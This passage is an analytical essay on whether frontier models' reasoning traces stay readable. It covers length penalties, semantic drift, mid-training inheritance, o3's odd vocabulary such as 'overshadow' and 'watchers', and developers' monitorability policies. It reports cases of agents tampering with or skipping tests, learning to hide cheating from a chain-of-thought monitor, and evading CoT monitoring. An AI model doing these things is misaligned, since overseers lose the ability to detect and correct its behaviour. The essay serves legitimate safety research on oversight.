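But having room to shorten reasoning readably doesn't mean training will keep it readable, since a length penalty rewards readable and obscure abbreviations equally. 1a3orn's argument therefore depends on the earlier claim about pretraining. The model is more likely to adopt the readable abbreviation because it already writes it more often, so training finds it first. This advantage shrinks once the model has used up the easy savings.

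Dense prose can also be hard to read while remaining English. One reader of 1a3orn's argument observed that a writer could invent new kinds of unintelligibility that were technically still English and that the writer could in principle explain. Orwell revised his essays for strangers to read, whereas the penalty measures only length, so a model's notes might be as compact as his sentences without being as clear. 1a3orn's point therefore answers the prediction of a new language well, but only partly answers Schoen's prediction of private notes.

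### Repetition that wastes tokens

Some of the strangest text in published traces is also very wasteful. nostalgebraist gave o3 a string of odd words that often appear in its own reasoning and asked it to think about them until it had worked out what they meant. At one point the model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row. If those 196 words helped with the task at all, they did so very inefficiently.

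1a3orn concludes that cost pressure should work against this kind of text. As long as it is less efficient than English, companies have an economic reason to remove it, and good training should make it rarer. On this view, o3's repetition is a defect that better training would fix while also improving performance, rather than an early sign of how very capable models will reason.

However, the incentive to delete tokens can be small. If the model cuts a garbled 250-token loop from the 4,000-token response in the earlier example, the reward for a correct answer rises from 0.950 to about 0.953, with the penalty strength still at 0.1 and the mean and spread of the other lengths held fixed. The cut raises the expected reward only if it turns fewer than about 1 in 300 correct answers into wrong ones. A length penalty would eventually remove a loop that did nothing, but it might leave one that helped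 even slightly, for instance by giving the model more computation before its next step.

The argument also assumes that developers apply a length penalty to the model in question. In *faul sname s shortform*, faul_sname recalls assuming this about OpenAI's reasoning models, then finding no reason to believe it. The timing of the penalty also matters. Schoen reports that o3's repeated loops were much rarer before its safety training. If safety training introduced the loops, a penalty applied only before it could not have removed them.

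1a3orn initially said that newer reasoning models seemed to do this less or not at all. Another participant replied that published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max looked much like o3's, and 1a3orn accepted this as good evidence. The expectation that cost pressure will eventually remove wasteful text may still be right, but it leaves open how many model generations that will take.

### A good starting point

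nostalgebraist places more weight on how a model reasons when reinforcement learning begins. If it can already reason clearly in words, successful attempts will mostly be clear ones, and training will reinforce that style along with the answers. If it starts with strange habits, training may reinforce those instead. In both cases the reward is the same, and neither style has to be better for solving problems.

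Early training on readable reasoning may "inoculate" a model against becoming illegible later, an idea that nostalgebraist based partly on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had said that it stopped directly training on the reasoning of its newer models, although it still began by training them on traces from earlier ones. If large-scale reinforcement learning always made reasoning illegible unless developers penalized illegibility, the newer models should have been harder to read than the earlier ones. nostalgebraist saw no such decline and suggested that the older traces had prevented it.

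This example became weaker when Anthropic later admitted that graders had seen some of the reasoning. Schoen argued that the models had therefore been under pressure to write legibly, and that people should be less confident in the good-starting-point hypothesis. nostalgebraist replied that showing reasoning to a grader in some fraction of episodes, without telling the grader what to do with it, is not obviously an effective way to keep it legible. OpenAI had deliberately trained on o3's reasoning during safety training, and this seems to have made the text worse. Schoen objected that fine-tuning on examples and rewarding a model for what a grader sees are different kinds of pressure, so the effect of one is a poor guide to the effect of the other.

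A model that starts reinforcement learning without any curated reasoning would be a cleaner test, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero comes close. Its developers reported mixed languages and poor readability, and they gave R1 additional training to fix these problems. Schoen sees the problems as what one would expect if habits from pretraining were not enough to keep reasoning readable. nostalgebraist recalls that R1-Zero's traces were still much more legible than o3's, even though DeepSeek had used a simple method and made little effort to keep them readable.

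The measurements don't settle whether R1's extra training made its reasoning more readable than R1-Zero's. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* gives R1-Zero an average illegibility score of 4.59 and R1 a score of 4.30, where higher is worse, which suggests that the extra training helped little. But in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran the R1 test with a different hosting company and got an average of only 2.30. R1-Zero's score might also depend on the host, so the small gap between the original scores is weak evidence about the effect of the extra training.

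nostalgebraist's main complaint about the opposing view is that it seems to permit any result. An illegible trace counts as evidence of what training does by default, while a legible one can always be the result of some undisclosed countermeasure. The good-starting-point hypothesis has a similar weakness, because its supporters can explain an illegible trace by saying that the model started badly. Developers could test both views by training copies of a model from two starting points, one with clear reasoning traces and one without, and by applying pressure for legibility to half of the copies from each. If the copies that started with clear traces stayed legible without the pressure, nostalgebraist would have a much stronger case.

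A human origin also doesn't guarantee that text is readable. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to estimate how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without putting it into words. It counts text as rooted in natural language if the model's writing style began with pretraining, even if the developer later distilled the model from others with garbled traces. Such a model has a human starting point by that definition but a bad one in nostalgebraist's sense. Readability therefore depends as much on how a style passes from one generation of models to the next as on where the style began.

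### Drift that costs nothing

Most of these arguments concern a language more efficient than English, but semantic drift can happen without any gain in efficiency. 1a3orn compares it to the language of a group of people isolated on a small island for four centuries. The language would probably change, but not necessarily in ways that suited the island better.

A length penalty affects drift only through the number of tokens:

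| Change in the trace | Effect on length | Effect of a length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats a garbled phrase | Longer | Discourages the change |
| The model uses "lantern" to mean "total", at one token each | None | None |
| The model replaces a familiar phrase with a one-token private symbol | Shorter | Encourages the change if answers stay correct |

Pressure to use fewer tokens therefore discourages the strange text that wastes the most tokens, but it doesn't stop a word from changing its meaning while staying the same length. A language-consistency reward wouldn't necessarily stop this either, because a word like "lantern" is still English when a model uses it to mean something else.

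A word's usage can drift slowly, though, when the change brings no advantage. In the earlier example, every update favored the shortened phrase. If each update instead multiplies or divides the odds by 1.01 at random, then after 1,000 updates the odds will typically have changed by a factor of only about 1.4, so a usage that began at 1% will probably still be near 1%. With a factor of 1.1 per update, the typical change is a factor of about 20, and the usage could reach 17%. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates that undirected drift depends heavily on how large and how random the updates are. If an odd usage happens to appear repeatedly in successful answers, the updates are no longer random and it can spread much faster.

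1a3orn considers drift unlikely because of the way pretraining mixes its data, the expected effects of mid-training, and how readily neural networks change, but admits to not having argued the point in full. Schoen thinks the evidence already favors drift, and says nothing shows that outcome-based training leaves meanings intact when developers take no steps to preserve them. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found no real correlation between illegible reasoning and performance, which is compatible with drift, since drift doesn't have to improve performance.

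The pretraining argument is therefore strongest as a reason to doubt that models will adopt a new language to save tokens, and weaker as a reason to doubt that words will change their meanings when they can do so without penalty.

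## The case that training pipelines and laboratory policy will decide

Developers can discourage unreadable reasoning, which outcome-based training does not penalize, by rewarding readable traces and choosing which earlier traces the next model learns from. Some participants in the dispute therefore think that readability will depend on training data and developers' rules, and little on pressure to use fewer tokens.

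If this view is right, legibility should depend more on the company than on how capable the model is. nostalgebraist, who has read traces from many model families, reports roughly that pattern, with o3 by far the hardest to follow and several more capable models from other companies easier. The view doesn't guarantee readable text, since a careless developer could pass garbled habits from one model to the next without any pressure on cost. Even very short traces could stay clear, though, if the developer took care.

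### How a style passes from one model to the next

Reinforcement learning produces a huge number of reasoning traces, and the checker has already marked which ones reached a correct answer. The developer can select some of the successful traces for the mid-training of its next model. That model then begins reinforcement learning already able to reason at length, which saves time, and the developer can train the following model on its successful traces. Distillation uses the same method with traces from a different model, such as a larger one or a competitor's.

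In mid-training, the new model learns to predict every token of earlier models' reasoning traces, so it learns useless words as readily as necessary ones. If those traces used "lantern" to mean "total", the new model would pick up that usage before it had solved any problems. It would pick up habits of clear writing in the same way.

1a3orn thinks that mid-training largely determines the style of a model's reasoning, and doubts that anyone will again take a model straight from human text to reinforcement learning. In this view, the GPT-5 models wrote like o3 because OpenAI had trained them on o3's traces to save time. That is a guess about OpenAI's methods, and another participant pointed out that the models might instead share a base model, the network that comes out of pretraining. Inheriting a style from an earlier model also can't explain new quirks, such as GPT-5.3-Codex using non-English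 words in its reasoning far more often than GPT-5 had.

A simple model shows how much depends on what the developer does between generations. Suppose that reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of an odd trace by k, and that a filter then removes a fraction f of the odd traces before the developer reuses the rest. If the next model starts out with the same mixture as its mid-training data, then

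odds in the next generation = k × (1 − f) × odds in this generation

The habit spreads when k × (1 − f) is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. The table starts with 1% odd traces and sets k to 3.

| Odd traces that the filter removes | Odd traces five generations later |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Half | 7% |
| 80% | 0.08% |

The numbers are invented, and k would not stay constant in practice. But a habit that is rare in one model could dominate a few generations later, and even a filter that misses a fifth of the odd traces could eliminate the habit.

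### Filtering old traces, and why a laboratory might not

One participant asked 1a3orn why OpenAI would not simply filter traces for legibility before training on them, and pointed to a similar proposal by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In the simplest version of such a filter, a language model would score each trace and the developer would discard those below some threshold.

DeepSeek did something similar when it built R1. It collected traces from a partly trained version of the model for another round of training, kept only those with correct answers, and also removed any that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. That left about 600,000 reasoning examples.

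A stricter filter could discard too much training data. If nearly all of o3's traces contained some odd wording, as the same participant suggested, OpenAI could not have assembled a clean set from them. Filtering might also remove the most valuable examples. Suppose a developer has 80,000 successful traces on easy problems and 20,000 on hard ones, and the filter rejects 5% of the easy traces and 60% of the hard ones. That leaves 76,000 easy traces and 8,000 hard ones, so the share from hard problems falls from 20% to less than 10%. 1a3orn guesses that OpenAI filtered lightly and was wary of doing more.

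A legibility filter would also miss semantic drift. It would remove a trace containing "lantern two, lantern folds under", but a trace in which "quiet route" has come to mean deleting a test looks like normal English, so it would be kept and used to train the next model.

Developers could also have a second model paraphrase the reasoning as it is written. A commenter suggested this in a discussion of *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, having noticed that one of OpenAI's models had started leaving out words such as "the" and "is". The second model would paraphrase each sentence, replacing any ambiguous or nonsensical one with the word "REMOVED", and the reasoning model would continue from the paraphrase. A private meaning that the second model did not understand would usually be lost before the reasoning model could use it. This addresses the problem more directly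 than filtering does, but the developer would have to run a second model, and the paraphrases would often be longer than the shorthand they replaced, so a developer trying to save tokens has little reason to adopt it.

### What readable text cost DeepSeek and OpenAI

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented case of a developer that wanted more readable reasoning and added training steps to get it. To avoid the mixed languages and poor readability of R1-Zero, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long, readable examples. It then ran reinforcement learning with a language-consistency reward, measured as the share of words in the trace that belonged to the target language. Finally, it fine-tuned the model again on filtered traces and ran more reinforcement learning.

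DeepSeek accepted the slight loss of performance from this reward for keeping to one language because people prefer text they can read. Such a loss could occur without any private code. 1a3orn points out that a model that copied a bilingual person's rough notes word for word would also lose reward for mixing languages, and might do slightly worse when it had to stop mixing them.

OpenAI researchers had measured a larger loss in 2024, in experiments called prover–verifier games. When they trained a model on grade-school math problems and rewarded only correct answers, its written solutions became harder to check, and people working under a time limit made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. The researchers then trained a smaller model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and rewarded the larger model, the prover, for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing.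 They also trained the prover to write wrong solutions that would fool the verifier, which gave the verifier harder cases to learn from.

This kept the solutions much easier for people to check, but the model gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when trained on correctness alone. The researchers called the difference a "legibility tax". Schoen cites the work as evidence that training for correct answers makes text less legible unless developers intervene. The work used easy problems and old models, so the size of the difference probably doesn't carry over to current models. The two developers also gave up performance for different goals, since DeepSeek wanted text in one language and OpenAI wanted arguments that a weaker reader could check.

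### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Anthropic stopped training directly on its models' reasoning starting with the Claude 4.5 generation. However, new models still learned from older reasoning traces, and graders accidentally saw some of the newer reasoning.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guesses that such leaks have affected every Claude model, and that habits have also carried over from older traces. If so, Anthropic has never produced a reasoning model free of pressure on its trace. Even without the leaks, a company that stops grading traces this year may still be training on traces shaped by last year's grading. A policy on grading therefore covers only part of what shapes the reasoning text, unless it also covers the source of the mid-training data.

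OpenAI says its practice is to keep reasoning traces away from the automated graders that score its models' attempts, but it has accidentally graded traces. It presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and a reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, gives early guidelines for the structured safety documentation that the company thinks developers should have to produce before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

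Hiding reasoning traces from graders also doesn't prevent other kinds of training on them. Fine-tuning during safety training, for example, seems to have made o3's repetitive loops more common. This surprised Schoen, who had the impression from OpenAI's papers that safety training hardly affected legibility.

### The risk in rewarding a better-looking trace

Developers have a good reason to keep traces away from graders. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained an agent on coding tasks where it could tamper with the tests, against its instructions. With an ordinary reward, the agent learned to cheat and said so in its trace, and a monitor that read only the trace caught nearly all of the cheating. The researchers then added the monitor's verdict to the reward. This helped early in training, when the agent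 became more capable without cheating more. With further training, it learned to write harmless-looking traces while still cheating at a significant rate.

The monitor in that experiment penalized the agent's stated plans, whereas a legibility reward would penalize only unclear wording. An agent that wrote "I will delete this test" would get full marks for clarity, so the experiment doesn't show that rewarding clear prose makes models hide their intentions. But a trace that left the plan out would also get full marks, and if vague sentences are easier to write clearly than detailed ones, training could favor vague ones. The resulting text might be fluent but contain less of the reasoning.

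Leaving traces ungraded does not fully protect them either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that grading only a model's outputs can still change its reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalize and write safe-looking traces too. And because each token depends on those before it, a safe-looking trace can make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. These effects are at least partly avoidable, since the paper's mitigations for them gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training did.

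Developers who leave the reasoning text alone get whatever drift outcome-based training produces, but if they push it toward readability, they may no longer know whether a readable trace is informative. Schoen thinks outsiders should become suspicious when a company's models suddenly begin to reason in polished English, because the company may have put pressure on the trace. 1a3orn would be more inclined to think the company had fixed a flaw in its training, which could produce a trace that looks the same.

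Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose a partial solution in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They add a training stage that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor or labels for good and bad behavior. They measure informativeness by mutual information, the quantity in the earlier example about word choices. Here, it is how much the trace reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output.

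Suppose the coding agent deletes the failing test in half of its attempts and repairs the program in the other half, so that without a trace, the uncertainty about its action is 1 bit. If it writes the same paragraph every time, the trace provides 0 bits of information about the action. If it writes "remove the test" before each deletion and "repair the function" before each repair, the trace provides the full bit. This objective doesn't penalize deletions, so the agent gains nothing by concealing them.

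Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, one of them because of compression, and monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged traces. These results give some support to the view that developers can choose monitorable reasoning, even after they have pushed a model to be brief.

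However, the objective doesn't require English. An agent that wrote "quiet route" before every deletion and "loud route" before every repair would also earn the full bit. The readability of the informative text would still depend on habits the model learned in earlier training, so a developer might need to combine this method with filtered mid-training data.

### Who benefits from readable traces

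Readable traces are useful to the people who build the models. Baker and colleagues monitored one of OpenAI's frontier training runs as it happened and found two tricks that had spread to nearly every training environment. One let the agent exit before all the tests had run, and the other let it skip tests. A monitor that saw the agent's reasoning as well as its actions caught 95% of these cases, while one that saw only the actions and outputs caught 60%. The team could then fix the environments. An agent that learns to skip tests isn't learning to program, so even a developer that cares only about capability has a reason to want this information.

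Readable reasoning also helps developers after an incident. If investigators can't follow what an agent wrote, they have to reconstruct its reasons from its actions or rely on a translation like the ones OpenAI printed in its report on misaligned agents. Developers who reuse a model's reasoning to train later models have another reason to keep it readable. If garbled passages are useless, as 1a3orn believes, every later model that learns to imitate them wastes tokens, and cleaning them up improves the training data.

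But using traces for debugging can put pressure on them. Baker and colleagues warn that a team which fixes only the flaws its trace monitor finds might gradually leave the model with the tricks the monitor can't detect. They had found no evidence of this effect.

The incentives on the other side come mostly from competition. Baker and colleagues list cost as one reason developers might put pressure on traces, and warn that shorter traces give a monitor less to read, though they had not yet seen this become a problem. They argue that developers may have to pay a "monitorability tax" by deploying models that are slightly weaker or more expensive. OpenAI has since described one form of this tax. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power to run. If only one company takes on this cost, it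 has to charge more than its rivals or accept a lower margin.

Customers are unlikely to reward OpenAI for keeping its models' reasoning readable, because they never see the raw traces. Companies have reasons to keep the traces hidden. Showing them to users would create pressure to make them comply with content policies. Baker and colleagues suggest avoiding this by having another model write summaries. Published traces also help competitors, who can distill them. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, protecting exact reasoning traces also matters for cyber safety. Outsiders can't easily notice when hidden traces become less readable, though secrecy itself doesn't make them so.

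Schoen doubts that the laboratories will be disciplined enough to counter drift, even when doing so takes few resources. This is a prediction about companies rather than models, and the companies' conduct since September 2026 gives some evidence about it.

### Commitments since September 2026

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, goes somewhat further. The company says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. It also says its requirements have slowed releases, and names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back. OpenAI is therefore willing to accept some commercial cost for safety, though testing monitorability is a weaker commitment than promising to preserve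 it.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 10, 2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more intelligent. One reason is that training on data generated by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes in its trace, as can reinforcement learning. A developer that trains new models on only its clearest traces could therefore preserve a readable style and still produce a model that is better at keeping information out of the trace. The study relies on indirect measures, which it describes as imperfect.

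draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing moving beyond monitoring of the chain of thought. Other safeguards would be valuable whether or not traces stay readable. But if the companies come to depend on them instead, they will have less reason to pay for legible reasoning.

OpenAI has since shown that it will release a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Its system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI disclosed this and released the model anyway, with expanded monitoring for misaligned behavior and stronger containment during internal training. thezvi sees no sign of a plan to reverse the trend. The test results don't show that Astra's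 traces have become illegible, because a model can evade a monitor while writing clear English.

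## What frontier models' traces have looked like, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders can read the full traces of some models but almost none of the traces of others. In 2025 Nous Research distinguished between them by dividing the number of characters each provider showed for a response, including both trace and answer, by the number of tokens it billed. Ordinary text has a little over three characters per token, so a much lower figure means that customers are paying for text they never see.

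| Models tested in 2025 | Visible characters per billed token | What customers probably saw |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 3 to 3.4 | The full trace |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.8 | Most of the trace, perhaps lightly filtered |
| Gemini models | About 1 | A condensed version |
| OpenAI's closed models and other Claude models | 0.3 | A short summary |

For the models in the last row, customers saw about a tenth as much text as the models wrote. Outsiders know the raw traces mostly through excerpts that the companies published and reports from evaluators who worked under nondisclosure agreements. Most of the text that readers find strangest comes from OpenAI, so there is the least evidence about the traces that matter most to the dispute.

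### o3's vocabulary

OpenAI's earlier reasoning models seem to have written fairly plainly. Baker and colleagues monitored a training run of a model in the same class as o1 or o3-mini. In describing that run, OpenAI said that frontier reasoning models commonly state their intentions very clearly. But OpenAI chose the published excerpts to illustrate cheating that a monitor had caught, so the typical trace was probably less clear.

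The traces of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, contain words with no obvious connection to the task, such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade". Many examples come from a 2025 paper on scheming by Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception. nostalgebraist compared o3's trace with R1's on the same chemistry question. R1's trace used complete sentences to work through a confusing compound name and raise the possibility that R1 had misread it. o3's trace began with a recognizable remark about the shape of a carbon ring, followed by "But vantage illusions parted" and, a little later, "Let's marinade." According to nostalgebraist, o3's traces on such questions typically start in odd but readable English and soon deteriorate.

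These words are common in o3's traces. Schoen and colleagues found "overshadow" up to 60,000 times more often there than in ordinary web text. At that ratio, a word that appears once in 10 million words of web text would appear six times in every thousand words of a trace. The odd words were also more common on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than in the tests for scheming, so they can't be only a side effect of scenarios that prompt a model to think about deception.

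Some of the phrases make sense in context. In one trace, the model writes that ChatGPT "is designed to disclaim illusions of oversight", which seems to mean that ChatGPT will deny that anybody is overseeing it. Schoen says that one can often roughly work out what "disclaim illusions of" means, as in this case, but that its meaning is much harder to guess in repetitive passages.

### Ordinary words with new meanings

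In March 2026 OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, in which Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied versions of o3 saved during its capabilities training, before any safety training. "Metagaming" is their term for reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee the model when nothing in the scenario mentions grading or oversight. They tracked words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" across five tests. The model rarely used these words early in training but used them more often later, and a growing share of the uses referred to graders or overseers outside the scenario.

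Frequency counts make "overshadow" easy to spot, but OpenAI needed extensive manual review to find words like "scoreboard" and "watchers", because a sentence about a scoreboard looks normal until someone asks which scoreboard it means. Two readers of 1a3orn's essay thought "watchers", at least, needed no special explanation. Anyone who writes down their thoughts might wonder who could read them, and stories about mind readers provide the vocabulary.

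"Redwood" is harder to explain that way. The word appeared up to 0.35 times per 1,000 reasoning tokens, or seven times in a trace of 20,000, and across the five tests o3 wrote it more often than "OpenAI". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noticed the word in GPT-5's traces and concluded that the model sometimes mistakenly attributed its evaluation to Redwood Research. OpenAI suggests that the model may not have been mistaken, since it seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation. The sentences make sense under either reading, so a monitor could choose the wrong one without any sign of the error.

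Schoen and nostalgebraist also disagree about the capitalized "Myself", which o3 often uses where a person would write "I". Schoen thinks it frequently refers to the writer of the hidden notes, as distinct from ChatGPT, which addresses the user. nostalgebraist at first suspected the same but later doubted it, because most uses looked interchangeable with "I" or "we". One of OpenAI's excerpts supports both views. It contains "Myself (analysis channel)", which names the channel that holds the hidden notes, and a few sentences later "Myself as ChatGPT".

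Reading whole traces doesn't necessarily resolve such questions. In the online discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen said that o3's reasoning was often so long, so nonlinear and so dependent on its own vocabulary that it fitted several incompatible explanations of the model's behavior. Schoen said that condensing a trace into one story felt like reading tea leaves.

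### What safety training added

In the most famous o3 excerpts, the model gets stuck in loops, repeating "disclaim", "illusions" and similar words dozens of times. Schoen now attributes this extreme repetition almost entirely to safety training, because the loops were much rarer before it.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the safety training for the model series that includes o3. The training teaches a model the text of OpenAI's safety specifications and trains it to reason explicitly about them before answering. Schoen says that part of this is fine-tuning directly on reasoning traces, so it changes how the model writes its reasoning as well as what it does. It is unclear why this would produce loops. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* speculates that contradictory training pressures on o3's reasoning made the model adversarial toward the people reading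 it, which might be related to the loops. Schoen compares two stages of one model and does not claim that this kind of fine-tuning always makes traces harder to read.

Even without the loops, o3's reasoning is not ordinary English. In a sample from before safety training, o3 considers whether a test could distinguish a cunning model from an incompetent one. A reader can follow the argument, but one sentence begins "But overshadow parted illusions" and then continues normally. nostalgebraist finds even these earlier traces much harder to read than those of any other developer's model.

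A length penalty during capabilities training can't be the direct cause of the loops, which appeared mainly after that training. It could more plausibly have caused the changes in word meaning, which were under way earlier. But the new usages don't look like abbreviations, since "watchers" and "scoreboard" are not obviously shorter than "graders" and "score".

OpenAI also measured the length of the traces, to check whether the model mentioned graders more often only because it was writing more. In one test, which pressures the model to falsify a water-treatment log, the proportion of traces with metagaming rose steadily while the number of reasoning tokens stayed roughly constant. So at least one large change in the content of o3's reasoning happened without the traces getting shorter. The test is weaker evidence about vocabulary, because OpenAI combined its data on word meanings from all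 five tests. A trace of constant length could also contain more reasoning if the model had learned to write more densely.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex

METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 contained excerpts in a very similar style. METR saw many mentions of "marinade" but could not determine what the model meant by it. In one excerpt, from a task that required prompting a weaker model to solve coding problems, GPT-5 wrote "Now we also must ensure marinade" and then named the model it was supposed to call. New oddities included stray pairs of quotation marks where a word should have been, and blocks of dots. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay found exactly 16 dots in nearly every block, so the model could hardly have been using the number of dots to keep count of anything.

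Sato, who works at METR, said that the published report left out some longer extracts from the traces but that the omissions did not affect its conclusions.

METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November 2025. Its staff analyzed the reasoning traces under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR found "limited evidence" that the traces contained less nonstandard language than GPT-5's, though the handful of excerpts it printed still included nonstandard uses of "marinade" and "illusions".

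A participant in the discussion with 1a3orn pointed to two GPT-5.2 traces printed at the end of a paper on how well models can control their reasoning text. Neither contained o3's characteristic words, although the style resembled o3's. Two traces can show that the model could write without the odd vocabulary, but they are very little evidence of how often it did.

Language mixing then rose sharply in GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) introduced in February. Apollo Research tested the model for OpenAI, and thezvi quotes its figures in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*:

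| Model | Reasoning tokens in non-Latin script | In a 20,000-token trace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | About 3 |
| A version of GPT-5.2 | 0.012% | About 2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 110 |

The share was therefore about 34 times higher than in GPT-5. Apollo reported that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones and were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. A reader with a translation tool could cope with the substitutions. At 1 token in about 180, they would not make a trace close to unreadable on the legibility scale of Emmons and colleagues.

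The evidence on later OpenAI models is mixed. Schoen says that newer models in the GPT-5 line write in much more polished, assistant-like English, a kind of change Schoen finds suspicious. But the translations in OpenAI's report on misaligned agents suggest that some of its 2026 traces are still hard to follow. OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra is about evidence that goes missing as traces get shorter. Outside evaluators continue to work with the developers. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists joint evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

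### Other developers' traces

According to nostalgebraist, the traces of models including Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi are much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Anyone can check this for the open-weight models by running them. 1a3orn found shorthand in open-weight traces, such as DeepSeek V3.2's, but no text that seemed random.

Arun Jose, who posts as Jozdien and wrote *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, gave a different account in the comments on 1a3orn's essay in October 2025. According to Jose, R1 and Grok 4 also produced strange traces, QwQ did to a lesser extent, Gemini probably did, and only Anthropic's models did not. Jose was surprised that people found GPT-5's reasoning shocking when so many earlier models had similar problems.

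The disagreement over R1 is partly about how the model was set up. Jose ran it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosting companies. nostalgebraist had used R1 there extensively and found that some hosts configured it badly, which made it produce what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", a jumble of unrelated words and fragments. The jumble also appeared in R1's answers, which suggests a fault in how the model was run rather than a private style of reasoning. Jose remembered the opposite pattern, with the readable traces coming from hosts that ran a compressed version of R1. Jose added that a less random sampling setting also reduced illegibility. nostalgebraist's later rerun with a different host, in which R1's answers also became more accurate, favors the configuration explanation for R1. It doesn't resolve the question for Grok 4, whose weights are not available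 for the same check.

Claude's traces are the usual example of readable reasoning, but outsiders have seen less of them than of the open-weight models' traces. One commenter on 1a3orn's essay suspected that Anthropic was rewarding legibility, and said it might also be showing users edited traces. Schoen finds Claude's prose suspiciously complete. A model under a length penalty might be expected to write "linter complaining" instead of "The linter is complaining", but Schoen sees little of even this mild compression in Anthropic's models.

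### Is OpenAI the exception?

nostalgebraist and Schoen agree that o3's traces are unusually hard to read. nostalgebraist concludes that something about OpenAI's training is unusual. Schoen concludes that OpenAI may be showing what outcome-based training does by default, while other companies, deliberately or not, have pushed their traces toward readable English.

The companies' disclosures do not rule out Schoen's view. In the October 2025 discussion, a commenter noted that OpenAI had said it did not train against its models' reasoning, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had not said whether they did. Anthropic's later admissions made hidden pressure on its models more plausible. Schoen argues that nobody outside Google DeepMind and xAI knows what pressure they applied to Gemini and Grok, so readable traces from those models are not evidence for either side.

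nostalgebraist has an argument that doesn't depend on the hidden text. OpenAI's models also have odd verbal habits in the answers that users read. o3 used unusual typography, and a chat version of GPT-5.2 often announced how it was going to handle a tense conversation, in headings such as "I want to say this gently (but firmly)". OpenAI has every reason to want its answers to read well, so these habits suggest a training process that reinforces stock phrases and fails to remove them. Similar habits in the traces would then be unsurprising, and would not tell anyone much about other companies' models.

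Schoen objects to explaining each new oddity as another fault in the training setup, because such explanations come after the fact and none predicted that GPT-5.3-Codex would start inserting foreign words. nostalgebraist replies that a new OpenAI model has a new quirk while new Claude models are as legible as before, as one would expect if OpenAI is the exception, but admits that this too is hindsight.

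1a3orn initially gave the o3 evidence little weight for a different reason. Outsiders had seen only what OpenAI and its partners chose to publish, and 1a3orn guessed that the published excerpts were the strangest in about a thousand. Another participant replied with the frequency data for "overshadow" and "Redwood", and asked why OpenAI would select its most embarrassing traces for its own blog. Schoen added that the scheming paper almost always printed randomly selected examples next to hand-picked ones. 1a3orn conceded, "I was wrong there; the weird words are very common."

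1a3orn accepted that the words are common but objected that the passages people quote are still selected, and said it would be useful to see whether "overshadow" also turns up in a trace about a grade-school math problem, where it would more clearly be filler. Schoen replied that the paper had already reported high rates of these words on GPQA, which has nothing to do with alignment. That answers most of the objection, but GPQA is hard, and the rate on easy problems could be quite different.

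1a3orn also warns against counting the same evidence several times. If GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max inherited their vocabulary from o3, or share a base model with it, then the strange words in all three models count as one observation about one company's training. This warning seems to apply to "marinade" and "illusions", but less so to the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex.

The traces outsiders have seen therefore support nostalgebraist's description better than Schoen's, because OpenAI's models stand out. These traces can't confirm nostalgebraist's explanation, because comparing companies can't show whether readable traces come from a better training process or from undisclosed pressure to write readably.

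### Did traces get stranger as they got shorter?

If pressure to use fewer tokens were the main cause of unreadable reasoning, the models that use the fewest tokens should tend to have the reasoning that is hardest to read. The table shows the available evidence on length and readability.

| Model | Length | Readability |
|---|---|---|
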